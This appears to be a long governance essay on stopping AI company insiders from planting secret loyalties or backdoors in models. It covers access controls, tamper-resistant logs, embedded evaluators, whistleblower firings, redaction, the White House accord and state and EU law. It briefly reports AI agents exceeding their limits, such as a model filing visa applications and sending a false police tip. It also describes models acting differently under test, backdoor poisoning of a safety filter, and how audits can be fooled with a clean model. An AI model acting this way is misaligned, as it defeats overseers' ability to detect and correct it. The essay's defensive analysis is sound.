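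An auditor would still need to know which names to try. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are only about 25 high-priority candidates, such as company leaders and senior officials, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with technical access. If an auditor tried each of the 25 names in 40 situations, with 20 conversations in each, the test would take 20,000 conversations, which a frontier company could easily run. Testing 2,000 names would take 1.6 million. The number of situations is the weak point, because an attacker can choose one the auditor didn't test.

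### Controls that would bind an executive

Under ordinary access rules, permissions tend to grow with seniority. A company could instead give its executives no standing access to weights, training data or models without safeguards. A chief executive needs to know what a model can do but rarely needs to handle its weights. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that companies apply "zero-trust" rules to executives too, which means that nobody gets access just because of their position. Forethought adds that companies could avoid ever training models without safeguards, although researchers use such models for testing. The people who administer the access system can switch these rules off, and so can anyone able to pressure them, which in most companies includes the chief executive. The board could require its own approval for any exception to the rules and for firing any of these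 administrators.

A two-person rule could also cover changes to training data and the launch of new models, but it is weak if an executive can choose the second person. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 employees may approve a change and each has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing to an improper request. An assigned approver would agree 5 per cent of the time, but an executive who could try all 30 would find a willing one 79 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^30), though each refusal might expose the attempt. The second approver should be someone the executive cannot choose, promote or dismiss. The chief executive could still bypass the rule by reorganising the team or declaring an emergency, unless both require board approval.

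Tamper-resistant logs record who did what, and are kept on storage that accepts new entries but does not let anyone change old ones. The most useful entries may be conversations between people and AI systems. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that an attacker will probably get an automated researcher to do the technical work, and will have to tell it what to do in fairly plain language. A log would capture that instruction if every model keeps one. An executive who cannot edit old entries may still be able to stop new ones, as OpenBrain's did, so any gap in the log should automatically alert the chair of the board's risk committee, and someone outside the company should hold a copy. Directors cannot read millions of entries, so they would need internal auditors to search them, perhaps with the help of another company's AI.

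Management can defeat an audit for hidden loyalties without touching the auditor's tools, by withholding the training data, allowing too little time or handing over a clean version of the model. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internals, its training data, the code and the code's change history. They should also check that the fingerprint of the model they tested matches that of the model in use. The monitoring software needs an audit as well. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that researchers needed only 32 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in a safety filter. Management could still end the audits unless they are required by a law or a contract that it cannot cancel alone.

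The remaining remedy is to share powerful capabilities among several parties, so that no leader gains an advantage over the others. Forethought would share different capabilities with different groups. AI that is good at political strategy should go to many users, or at least to staff, directors, auditors and all the main parties. Hacking tools should go first to those who protect critical systems. Military research should not be shared widely, but several government bodies should oversee it. Forethought considers access by a single actor the worst arrangement in every case. A total ban on using a capability is safe only if nobody can evade it.

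If the company only sells access over the internet, it can end this kind of sharing at any time, and a government can order it to, but the company cannot cut off a rival that has a comparable model of its own.

Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but still expects them to help, because many people who would take power if given the chance would not work for months to create that chance. I find this persuasive for executives who are tempted by an opportunity, but less so for one who has planned for years. A control is useful against the second kind mainly if switching it off alerts someone who can still act.

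### Whether a plot would need too many helpers

One objection is that one person cannot corrupt a frontier model alone, which was largely true in 2025. Forethought itself believed that planting a loyalty in a prominent model would take so much technical work that somebody would notice.

This protection is stronger when more people have to help with the plan. Suppose each of them has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing it. With 60 helpers, the chance that nobody does is under 5 per cent (0.95^60). With three, it is 86 per cent. As a company hands tasks from engineers to AI agents, the plan needs fewer human helpers and is more likely to stay secret.

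Involving many people does not guarantee that someone will speak up, either. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen, whose engineers built software that detected official emissions tests and made the cars run cleanly only during them. Volkswagen sold the cars for years before outside researchers exposed the fraud. OpenAI employees showed in 2023 that they could overpower a board, but they did it to bring back their chief executive.

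Companies can preserve some of this protection deliberately. Forethought suggests that separate human teams should control different stages of development even after AI could run them all. This would take money and time, and managers would be under constant pressure to drop it.

### Rivals and governments

Competition is a stronger obstacle. A loyalty planted at one company will probably not appear at another, since the same plotter would have to get into both. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI from several developers and use the systems to check one another's work. Such checks are realistic for now because the leading US companies have similar capabilities. They could fail if one company pulled far ahead, because its model might be able to deceive the weaker ones. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, it is more likely than not that one company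 will pull far ahead.

The AI Futures Project thinks a suitably concerned government could stop executives from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misaligned AI. It recommends early transparency, then tamper-proof oversight of everyone at the company. In its scenario, the government has the power to intervene but uses it too late.

A government may also want loyal AI for itself. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* observes that the US executive branch has strong reasons to look for models that favour a company or a foreign state, but no reason to look for models that favour the branch itself. The bodies best placed to test frontier models all belong to that branch. Handing the audits to the government would therefore protect the public from a company's chief executive but not from a president. Giving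 legislators and independent auditors access to the same evidence would reduce that risk.

### When the board is on the leader's side

Most of these controls depend on a board that is willing to use them, and some boards will not be. The chief executives of Meta and SpaceX can replace directors who resist. At other companies, directors may admire the chief executive, share in the profits or believe what they are told. OpenAI's founders discussed the danger of an unaccountable leader early on. In an email disclosed in Musk's lawsuit and quoted by the AI Futures Project, Ilya Sutskever argued against creating "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

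AI creates a new way to capture a board. The members of OpenBrain's oversight committee kept their votes but took advice from a model that served someone else. Real directors face a milder version of the same risk when they use their company's own AI to summarise logs or assess a request from the chief executive. They should use another developer's system for that work.

Directors could also join the plot. A board therefore needs the power to refuse changes and read the logs, but it should not be able to order secret changes or delete the logs. At least one alarm should go to someone whom neither the board nor the chief executive appoints. An honest board would lose little under these limits.

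### Who decided who could use Mythos

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how a sensible security decision can also concentrate power. Anthropic let selected partners repair their software first, which is close to what Forethought recommends for hacking tools. This also spread the capability more widely than keeping the model internal would have, although access leaked beyond the partners on the first day.

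But Anthropic chose the partners and could refuse others. According to *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei later said that the company had held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms controlled from China. Many people would agree with both decisions, but they were national security decisions made by a private company whose managers the public cannot vote out.

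In June the US government took over part of that role. On 12 June Anthropic disabled some access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to comply with an export-control directive (PYMNTS, 2026, *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns*). Some early testers, including the technology companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for trusted defenders but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). More than 100 companies and institutions were to get access (The Business Times, 2026, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*).

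The restricted release probably reduced danger for a while, since defenders could look for flaws before most attackers had a comparable tool. Nobody can say by how much without knowing what attackers would have done with an open release. The restriction also concentrated decision-making power, first in Anthropic and then in Anthropic and the US government together. Power was less widely shared than the number of partners suggests, because Anthropic kept the weights and partners had only a service that others could withdraw, as the European agency discovered.

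The company could have kept the benefit while giving up some of its discretion. It could have published its criteria for choosing partners, let an outside panel hear appeals from those it refused, and set the restrictions to expire on a fixed date unless the panel renewed them. It could also have logged its own executives' use of Mythos as strictly as its partners' use, and let the panel read both sets of logs.

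## Where secrecy and scrutiny conflict

If Anthropic let an outside panel read its logs of how partners used Mythos, the panel's members would learn whose software had unrepaired flaws, and spies would have good reason to recruit them. Directors, auditors and evaluators pose the same problem, because they need to see secret information in order to judge it, and anyone who sees it could leak it.

### What compartments hide from colleagues

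Compartmentalisation is the main defence against leaks of research insights, as RAND's study of them explains, but it also reduces the number of staff who could recognise wrongdoing. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 researchers can read everything about a project that management is running improperly. Each has a 2 per cent chance of recognising the problem and reporting it within a year, and a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the project's secrets. The chance that at least one of them reports the problem is 98 per cent (1 − 0.98^200), and the chance that at least one leaks is 63 per cent (1 − 0.995^200). If the company restricts the project to 20 people, the chance of a leak falls to about 10 per cent, but the chance of a report also falls, to 33 per cent.

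The true loss can be larger, because compartments may also split up the evidence. One team may know that an executive asked for an odd set of training data, while another knows that a model has started to favour certain names. Neither fact is alarming by itself, and nobody knows both. Something similar happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when the leaders responding to the crashed service did not know about the message board that on-call staff had identified eight days earlier. Nobody had planned that division as a security measure, but formal compartments would have forbidden the teams to share what they knew.

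A few well-placed reviewers can uncover much of what compartments hide. Suppose the company lets five reviewers into the 20-person project, each with a 20 per cent chance of finding and reporting the problem. The chance of a report rises from 33 to 78 per cent, while the chance of a leak rises only from about 10 to 12 per cent. This works only if the reviewers are much more likely than ordinary colleagues to notice a problem and speak up. That may be true of reviewers with time, expertise and an independent boss, but it probably isn't true of those who report to the project's leader.

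### Safety research on restricted models

Much of today's safety research consists of experiments on the strongest model available. Researchers try out a monitor, for example, then look for ways the model could get round it. Results from a weaker model may not carry over, so a company that limits access to its best model also limits this work. Researchers wait longer for approvals and have fewer colleagues to discuss their results with.

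Interpretability research, the study of a model's internal calculations, conflicts particularly with limits on outgoing data. Suppose researchers record 10,000 two-byte numbers from each of a model's 100 layers for every word fragment it reads. A study of a million fragments would produce 2 terabytes of data, as much as the weights in the earlier example. Exporting the data at 1 megabyte a second would take 23 days, and the transfer would look just like theft to the security team.

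The company can avoid most of this by having the researchers work with the data inside the isolated network. They could run any analysis they liked but take out only the results, which a second person would check. They would still remember insights from the data, which that check cannot remove.

Outside testers have had even less access. Until recently, they often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Outsiders also learn little from these tests about the company's monitoring or how it responds to warnings. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. A company that denies outsiders access to early versions for security reasons therefore rules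 out some of the most useful tests.

### How insider-threat programmes catch critics

An insider-threat programme looks for employees who might steal or sabotage. Its software typically records who opens or copies which files and who sends material outside the company. Someone gathering evidence of a safety problem may do all of these things too.

Suppose a company of 3,000 people employs 3 spies and 30 people collecting evidence for a complaint. Software that flags 80 per cent of both groups and 1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 56 people. Two or three would be spies and 24 would be preparing complaints. Even if the security team doesn't want to punish critics, it will spend much of its time investigating them, and management will learn who they are.

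### The 2023 intrusion and Leopold Aschenbrenner

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, although the FBI was better placed to find out whether that was true.

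Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign states from stealing its model weights and research secrets. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he first showed the memo to colleagues and a few leaders, and then, after a serious security incident some weeks later, to a couple of board members. He said human resources gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

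OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for leaking. He said the supposed leak was a document about safety and security preparations, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. According to him, sharing drafts this way was normal at OpenAI, and the company told him it was firing him rather than warning him again because of the memo.

OpenAI told the Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. It disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the intrusion and told the board about it before he joined. If so, a different incident probably prompted him to approach directors, although the Times took his remarks to refer to the 2023 intrusion.

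Neither side disputes that the intrusion happened, that Aschenbrenner raised security concerns with the company, or that he shared a document with outsiders. They disagree about whether the document was confidential and whether the memo contributed to his dismissal. Without the memo, the document and the investigators' notes, outsiders cannot tell who is right.

The warning matters more for governance than the dismissal does. A company may reasonably punish an employee for sending secrets to outsiders, but directors are insiders. If OpenAI did warn Aschenbrenner for showing them a memo about security, it was treating its own board as a possible source of leaks.

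### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI had a similar dispute with the three safety researchers it fired in the autumn of 2026. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

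OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly broke its rules on handling information, but gave no specifics. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and that the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. The three wrote in a joint letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Aschenbrenner said the same about his document.

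The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. The researchers also wrote that current employees had become afraid to speak up, which would be harder for outsiders to detect.

Both sides could be telling the truth about what happened. If a company's information rules are so strict that half the staff break one each year, investigating ten critics will turn up about five violations, even if critics break the rules no more often than their colleagues. The violations would be real, but they would not explain why the company investigated those employees.

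Internal auditors could test whether a company uses security violations as a pretext for firing critics by comparing people who committed similar violations. They could check whether the company fired critics more often than other staff, and how each investigation began. The board could also require its own approval before anyone investigates an employee who has recently raised a concern. That would delay some investigations of real spies, so the security team should still be able to cut off access immediately.

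### What evaluators were promised and what they have received

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with lasting access to a company's systems and staff, similar to an employee's. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access of this kind, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Independent evaluators are supposed to see that material and share their conclusions. Anthropic began this arrangement with METR in October. It also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

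OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI offered "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. METR, for example, will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

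| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | "Employee-like", with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Selected models and training checkpoints, related data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| What the company may remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
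| What evaluators may say about it | That redactions occurred, and whether their findings depended on them | How redactions affect their conclusions, and which questions they could not assess |

The narrower access at OpenAI helps security somewhat, since an evaluator who studies one training run does not need to see the others. But it also means the company decides where its evaluators look. OpenAI's agents first misbehaved in places where staff did not expect trouble, and an evaluator assigned to a different run would have missed the misbehavior.

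Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. For now, even evaluators with full access can only ask questions, warn and publish, not stop a release.

### Who may publish

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive details, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). The importance of this became clear on 5 November, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

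METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate safety reason, but it is also commercially convenient. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

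By contrast, redactions had hardly affected METR's four-company study earlier in the year. Two studies are too few to establish a trend, but companies may well redact more as evaluators get closer to their valuable secrets.

The access was still worthwhile. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning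 threshold. Readers of the public report alone could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

An evaluator can also assess a company's redactions. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed both the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons for them. The public still cannot see the redacted evidence, but it learns whether an informed outsider thinks the company had good reason to remove it.

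Apollo Research may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This stops Apollo from publishing a misunderstanding as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over which of its employees' statements Apollo can publish. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

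None of these reasons for redaction applies to the company's directors. The evaluators should send them the full report directly, because management could otherwise shorten it again before the board sees it.

### Security at the evaluators

Thieves seeking an AI company's secrets can also target its outside evaluators. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes precautions much like an AI company's. Only the researchers who work on an unreleased model can see its answers, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise deflecting questions in mock conversations. The policy lists even denying that METR has access to something as a possible slip, because people can use the denial to work out what METR does have.

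These precautions did not prevent every mistake. In March 2026 a METR researcher with no access to sensitive material ran AI agents on a personal server. A flaw in the software switched off its login check, and an attacker asked one of the agents for its access key. The attacker used public models for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000, according to METR (2026). METR normally uses so much computing that the theft did not stand out.

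In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems with the help of AI agents. At about the same time, a flaw in METR's public transcript viewer made some outputs from sensitive models accessible in principle. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR believes the attackers never discovered it. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal ones.

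Embedding evaluators in a company can be safer than sending data to their own computers. METR's team at Anthropic works in the company's offices on its equipment, so Anthropic's access limits and logs can cover the evaluators too. But the company can then see what the evaluators are examining and whom they are interviewing. An employee who wants to warn them privately would need a channel outside the company's systems.

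Evaluators also need financial independence. Anthropic says they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR relies on donations, but it discloses that AI companies have given it model access and computing credits. The companies can pressure METR without paying it, because it could do little evaluation without that access.

### Checking a finding that nobody may publish

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 are an extreme case, since publishing the full evidence could help people attack systems in use. Anthropic was able to publish its earlier findings, which did not affect any system in use. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES.

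How an attack can be checked depends on the kind of attack. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered the keys. An attack that only reduces the work needed to break a cipher is harder to check, because it may still take too long to run. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts must confirm that it proves the right statement.

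If an attack is fast enough to run, its discoverer can demonstrate it without explaining it. A checker creates ten new key pairs, keeps the private keys and hands over the public ones. If the discoverer returns all ten private keys, they could not realistically have guessed them. If the attack is too slow to run, someone has to read the method, so the discoverer must find a competent reader who will keep it secret.

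Britain's National Cyber Security Centre played a similar role in December. After a US government briefing, it confirmed that a discovery about cryptography now in use was new and valid, and said it saw no immediate threat, as the news site The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. The centre did not publish the method, and organisations did not need it to know that they should move to newer standards sooner.

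The confirmation has limits because the agency heard about the discovery from another government and is part of GCHQ, the British intelligence service that also intercepts communications. An intelligence service may benefit from keeping a weakness secret for longer than the public would like. A second opinion from academic cryptographers under a confidentiality agreement would therefore help, although a few more people could then leak the method.

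Anthropic and OpenAI could also publish a hash of the complete findings now. When they release the findings, anyone could compute the hash and confirm that nobody had changed them. A board could do the same with a confidential report about a dangerous model.

Confidential checking works less well for most AI safety questions. Experts can agree on whether an attack recovers a cryptographic key, but METR found that much of the redacted evidence about Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations. Several evaluators should read such evidence separately, and each should publish how confident they are.

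### Four ways to share a secret with its overseers

The table compares four arrangements that let somebody check sensitive information without making it public.

| Arrangement | What it allows | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared directors | Some directors can read classified material and question intelligence officials | The government influences who can oversee the company, and the other directors must rely on colleagues |
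| Secure reading rooms | Directors and evaluators can read full reports without taking copies away | Readers work slowly, cannot easily consult specialists, and may reveal their interests to the company |
| A separate reporting channel for security staff | They can describe secret incidents to someone outside management | Few people know about each incident, so the company may guess who reported it |
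| Public notice of a confidential report | Outsiders know that a report exists and can ask about it | Outsiders cannot judge the evidence, and the notice may alert an attacker |

Cleared directors have a precedent in the US defence industry, where some contractors with foreign owners must have a committee of cleared directors and managers to oversee the protection of classified work. An AI company would need at least two cleared directors, preferably including some the chief executive did not propose. They should be free to tell the full board what they recommend, even if they cannot give all their reasons. Otherwise the other directors might vote on a release without knowing that their cleared colleagues oppose it.

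A reading room works for long documents that change slowly, such as risk reports, but not for emergencies. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for resolving severe alerts leaves no time for a director to travel to a locked room. The board should therefore use the room to set rules in advance and to review afterwards how staff applied them.

Security staff need their own channel for reporting concerns because an ordinary complaints team may not have permission to hear about a secret incident. Whoever receives the reports should have access to every compartment, or at least the power to obtain it, and should report to the board committee. If only five people knew about an incident, a report from one of them is barely anonymous, whatever protection whistleblowing laws offer. Requiring everyone who knew about a serious incident to submit a written account would help, because the person with a complaint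 would then not stand out.

To keep the public informed, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a record of every consequential decision. A supervisor would read the full record, while the public would read a summary that names who made each decision and notes whether anyone challenged it. The challengers' names would stay confidential. The company could withhold other details for a stated reason and period, but it could never hide the record's existence.

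Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to disclose in 2023 that a hacker had read its internal messages, and to name whoever decided not to call the FBI. The public would have learned of the intrusion about fifteen months sooner. A short delay would have been reasonable if OpenAI was still trying to remove the hacker, but it could hardly have given that reason after telling its whole staff about the intrusion in April 2023.

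## Outside audits and legal duties

When a hacker read OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, no law written for frontier AI companies required OpenAI to tell anyone. By December 2026, six leading companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. California and the European Union had rules in force by then, and New York's were due to start on 1 January 2027. Under older laws, shareholders can also sue directors who ignore serious risks, and listed companies must disclose serious cyber incidents. These measures differ most in who can see a failure, whether anyone can order the company to fix it, and what happens if the company refuses.

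### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord's language about models that hack to the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that summer.

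webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised. Internal controls should monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, and keep them from getting into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work and make sure staff fix any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls independently. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

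The board committee could help most with the reporting problem, because the outside auditor's findings would reach directors without passing through management. The internal team resembles an internal audit function, but the accord does not require it to be independent of the managers it checks. The team also helps with repairs, so it may assess its own work.

None of the accord's four layers mentions protecting model weights or algorithmic insights from theft. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes wording that includes "cybersecurity", but as an area in which companies must monitor their models, alongside biosecurity and chemical threats. A company could therefore pass an audit of all four layers while a criminal gang copied its best model.

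The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The promise about directors is weaker, because the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

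On these dates, the auditor arrives a month before the standards it is supposed to audit against. Even the rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks, so an auditor who started on 31 December would finish between 11 and 25 February, after the committee's first meeting. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Where no suitable committee exists yet, managers will also choose the auditor before the directors who are meant to rely on it have met. Since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, US law has required the audit committees of listed companies to hire the companies' financial auditors, and AI companies could adopt the same rule for safety auditors.

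Some companies had parts of this structure before the deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI have embedded evaluators, Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and OpenAI's foundation has a committee that can halt releases. Independence is harder to establish at Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, because their chief executives can replace the directors on any committee.

The accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The task force has since taken a firmer tone. Days before it adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), it told companies to report and immediately correct rogue behaviour by their AI, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump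 AI directive sparks questions*). Anthropic's AI had also sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The task force called the process of reporting and correction "not optional". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, describe this as a striking assertion of federal authority so soon after the president had endorsed a voluntary system.

The government has other ways to punish a company that refuses. It used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models in June and excluded the company from defence work after a dispute over military use. Fear of such measures may lead a company to honour the accord, but the government can also use them for reasons unrelated to safety, and a company cannot predict when it will.

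In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions open. Wheeler's objection applies most clearly to the auditor, whose contract could, for example, cover only released models, even though many of the worst incidents of 2026 happened in training and testing. Still, a company that has publicly promised an audit will find it embarrassing to have none, and the accord leaves room for later laws to make the promises compulsory.

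### A standards body run by the companies

Auditors need standards to audit against. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Common standards would make audits comparable. They could also make companies less reluctant to pay for strong security, which each now hesitates to do alone. If an industry body required SL4 protection for certain internal models, every member would bear the cost. The companies also know better than anyone else which security measures researchers can tolerate.

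But the companies that must meet the standards would also write them, and they have an interest in setting a level that all of them already reach. In the US brokerage industry, the self-regulator FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the business, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must approve most of its rules. An AI self-regulator without oversight would have no equivalent check on weak rules. Expulsion would also have little effect if a company could keep training models afterwards. Competition regulators may object if rivals use a safety body to agree on what to sell or when.

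### What a frontier AI audit would examine

The January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing is much more demanding than the accord. It defines an audit as one in which a third party, with deep and secure access to non-public information, rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and checks its systems and practices against relevant standards. Its scope includes internal deployment, information security and how a company makes safety decisions. Auditors would assess the risks of misuse, unintended model behavior and theft, as well as wider social harms.

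The proposal grades audits by AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, which measure how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the company is. An AAL-1 audit examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company supplies. Higher levels add access, time and independent checking. AAL-4 means continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. It recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The top levels need methods that nobody has fully developed yet.

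A board with a clean AAL-1 report would know that the auditors found no serious problem in what management showed them. The report would be poor protection against the dishonest executive in the earlier scenario, who could show the auditors a clean version of the model.

The proposal would have auditors examine models, computing hardware and governance together because a finding about one can depend on the others. For example, a model might refuse to help with cyberattacks in every test, but that result gives little assurance if a second copy runs without filters on another cluster or an executive can waive the filters with one phone call. An auditor who looked only at the model would miss both problems.

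Auditors can also use hardware records to check what managers say. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours, but its logs of training and other work account for only 68 million. The missing 4 million would keep about 5,600 chips busy all month, enough for a substantial undeclared project. The gap might have an innocent cause, such as faulty chips, but the auditors would know to ask about it. This check would not catch someone who used a small amount of extra training to plant a secret loyalty in a model, because that takes too little computing power to stand out.

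Auditors have failed in other industries, often because the client paid them and could replace them. AI auditors will have only a handful of possible clients at first, so losing one may mean losing much of their income. Longer contracts that only the board committee can end would reduce that risk. An auditor can qualify its opinion, resign or publish what its contract allows, but it can't force the company to fix problems, so someone else has to insist on repairs.

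### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law and removed a ban on releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was the only part of either law that would have directly prohibited a release.

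The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers whose most capable models reach the European market. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act and has to demonstrate compliance in another way.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code |
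|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Security of weights | Publish and follow a plan to protect unreleased weights; no minimum level | Largely follows California | Set and meet a security goal covering insiders, non-state attackers and other expected threats |
| Internal governance | Explain how the company ensures it follows its framework; report on risks from internal use | Largely follows California | Assign responsibility for oversight, managing risks, monitoring and independent assurance, with enough resources |
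| Staff | No retaliation against safety staff; an anonymous channel | No special channel; general state employment law applies | No retaliation; yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy; EU whistleblower law |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
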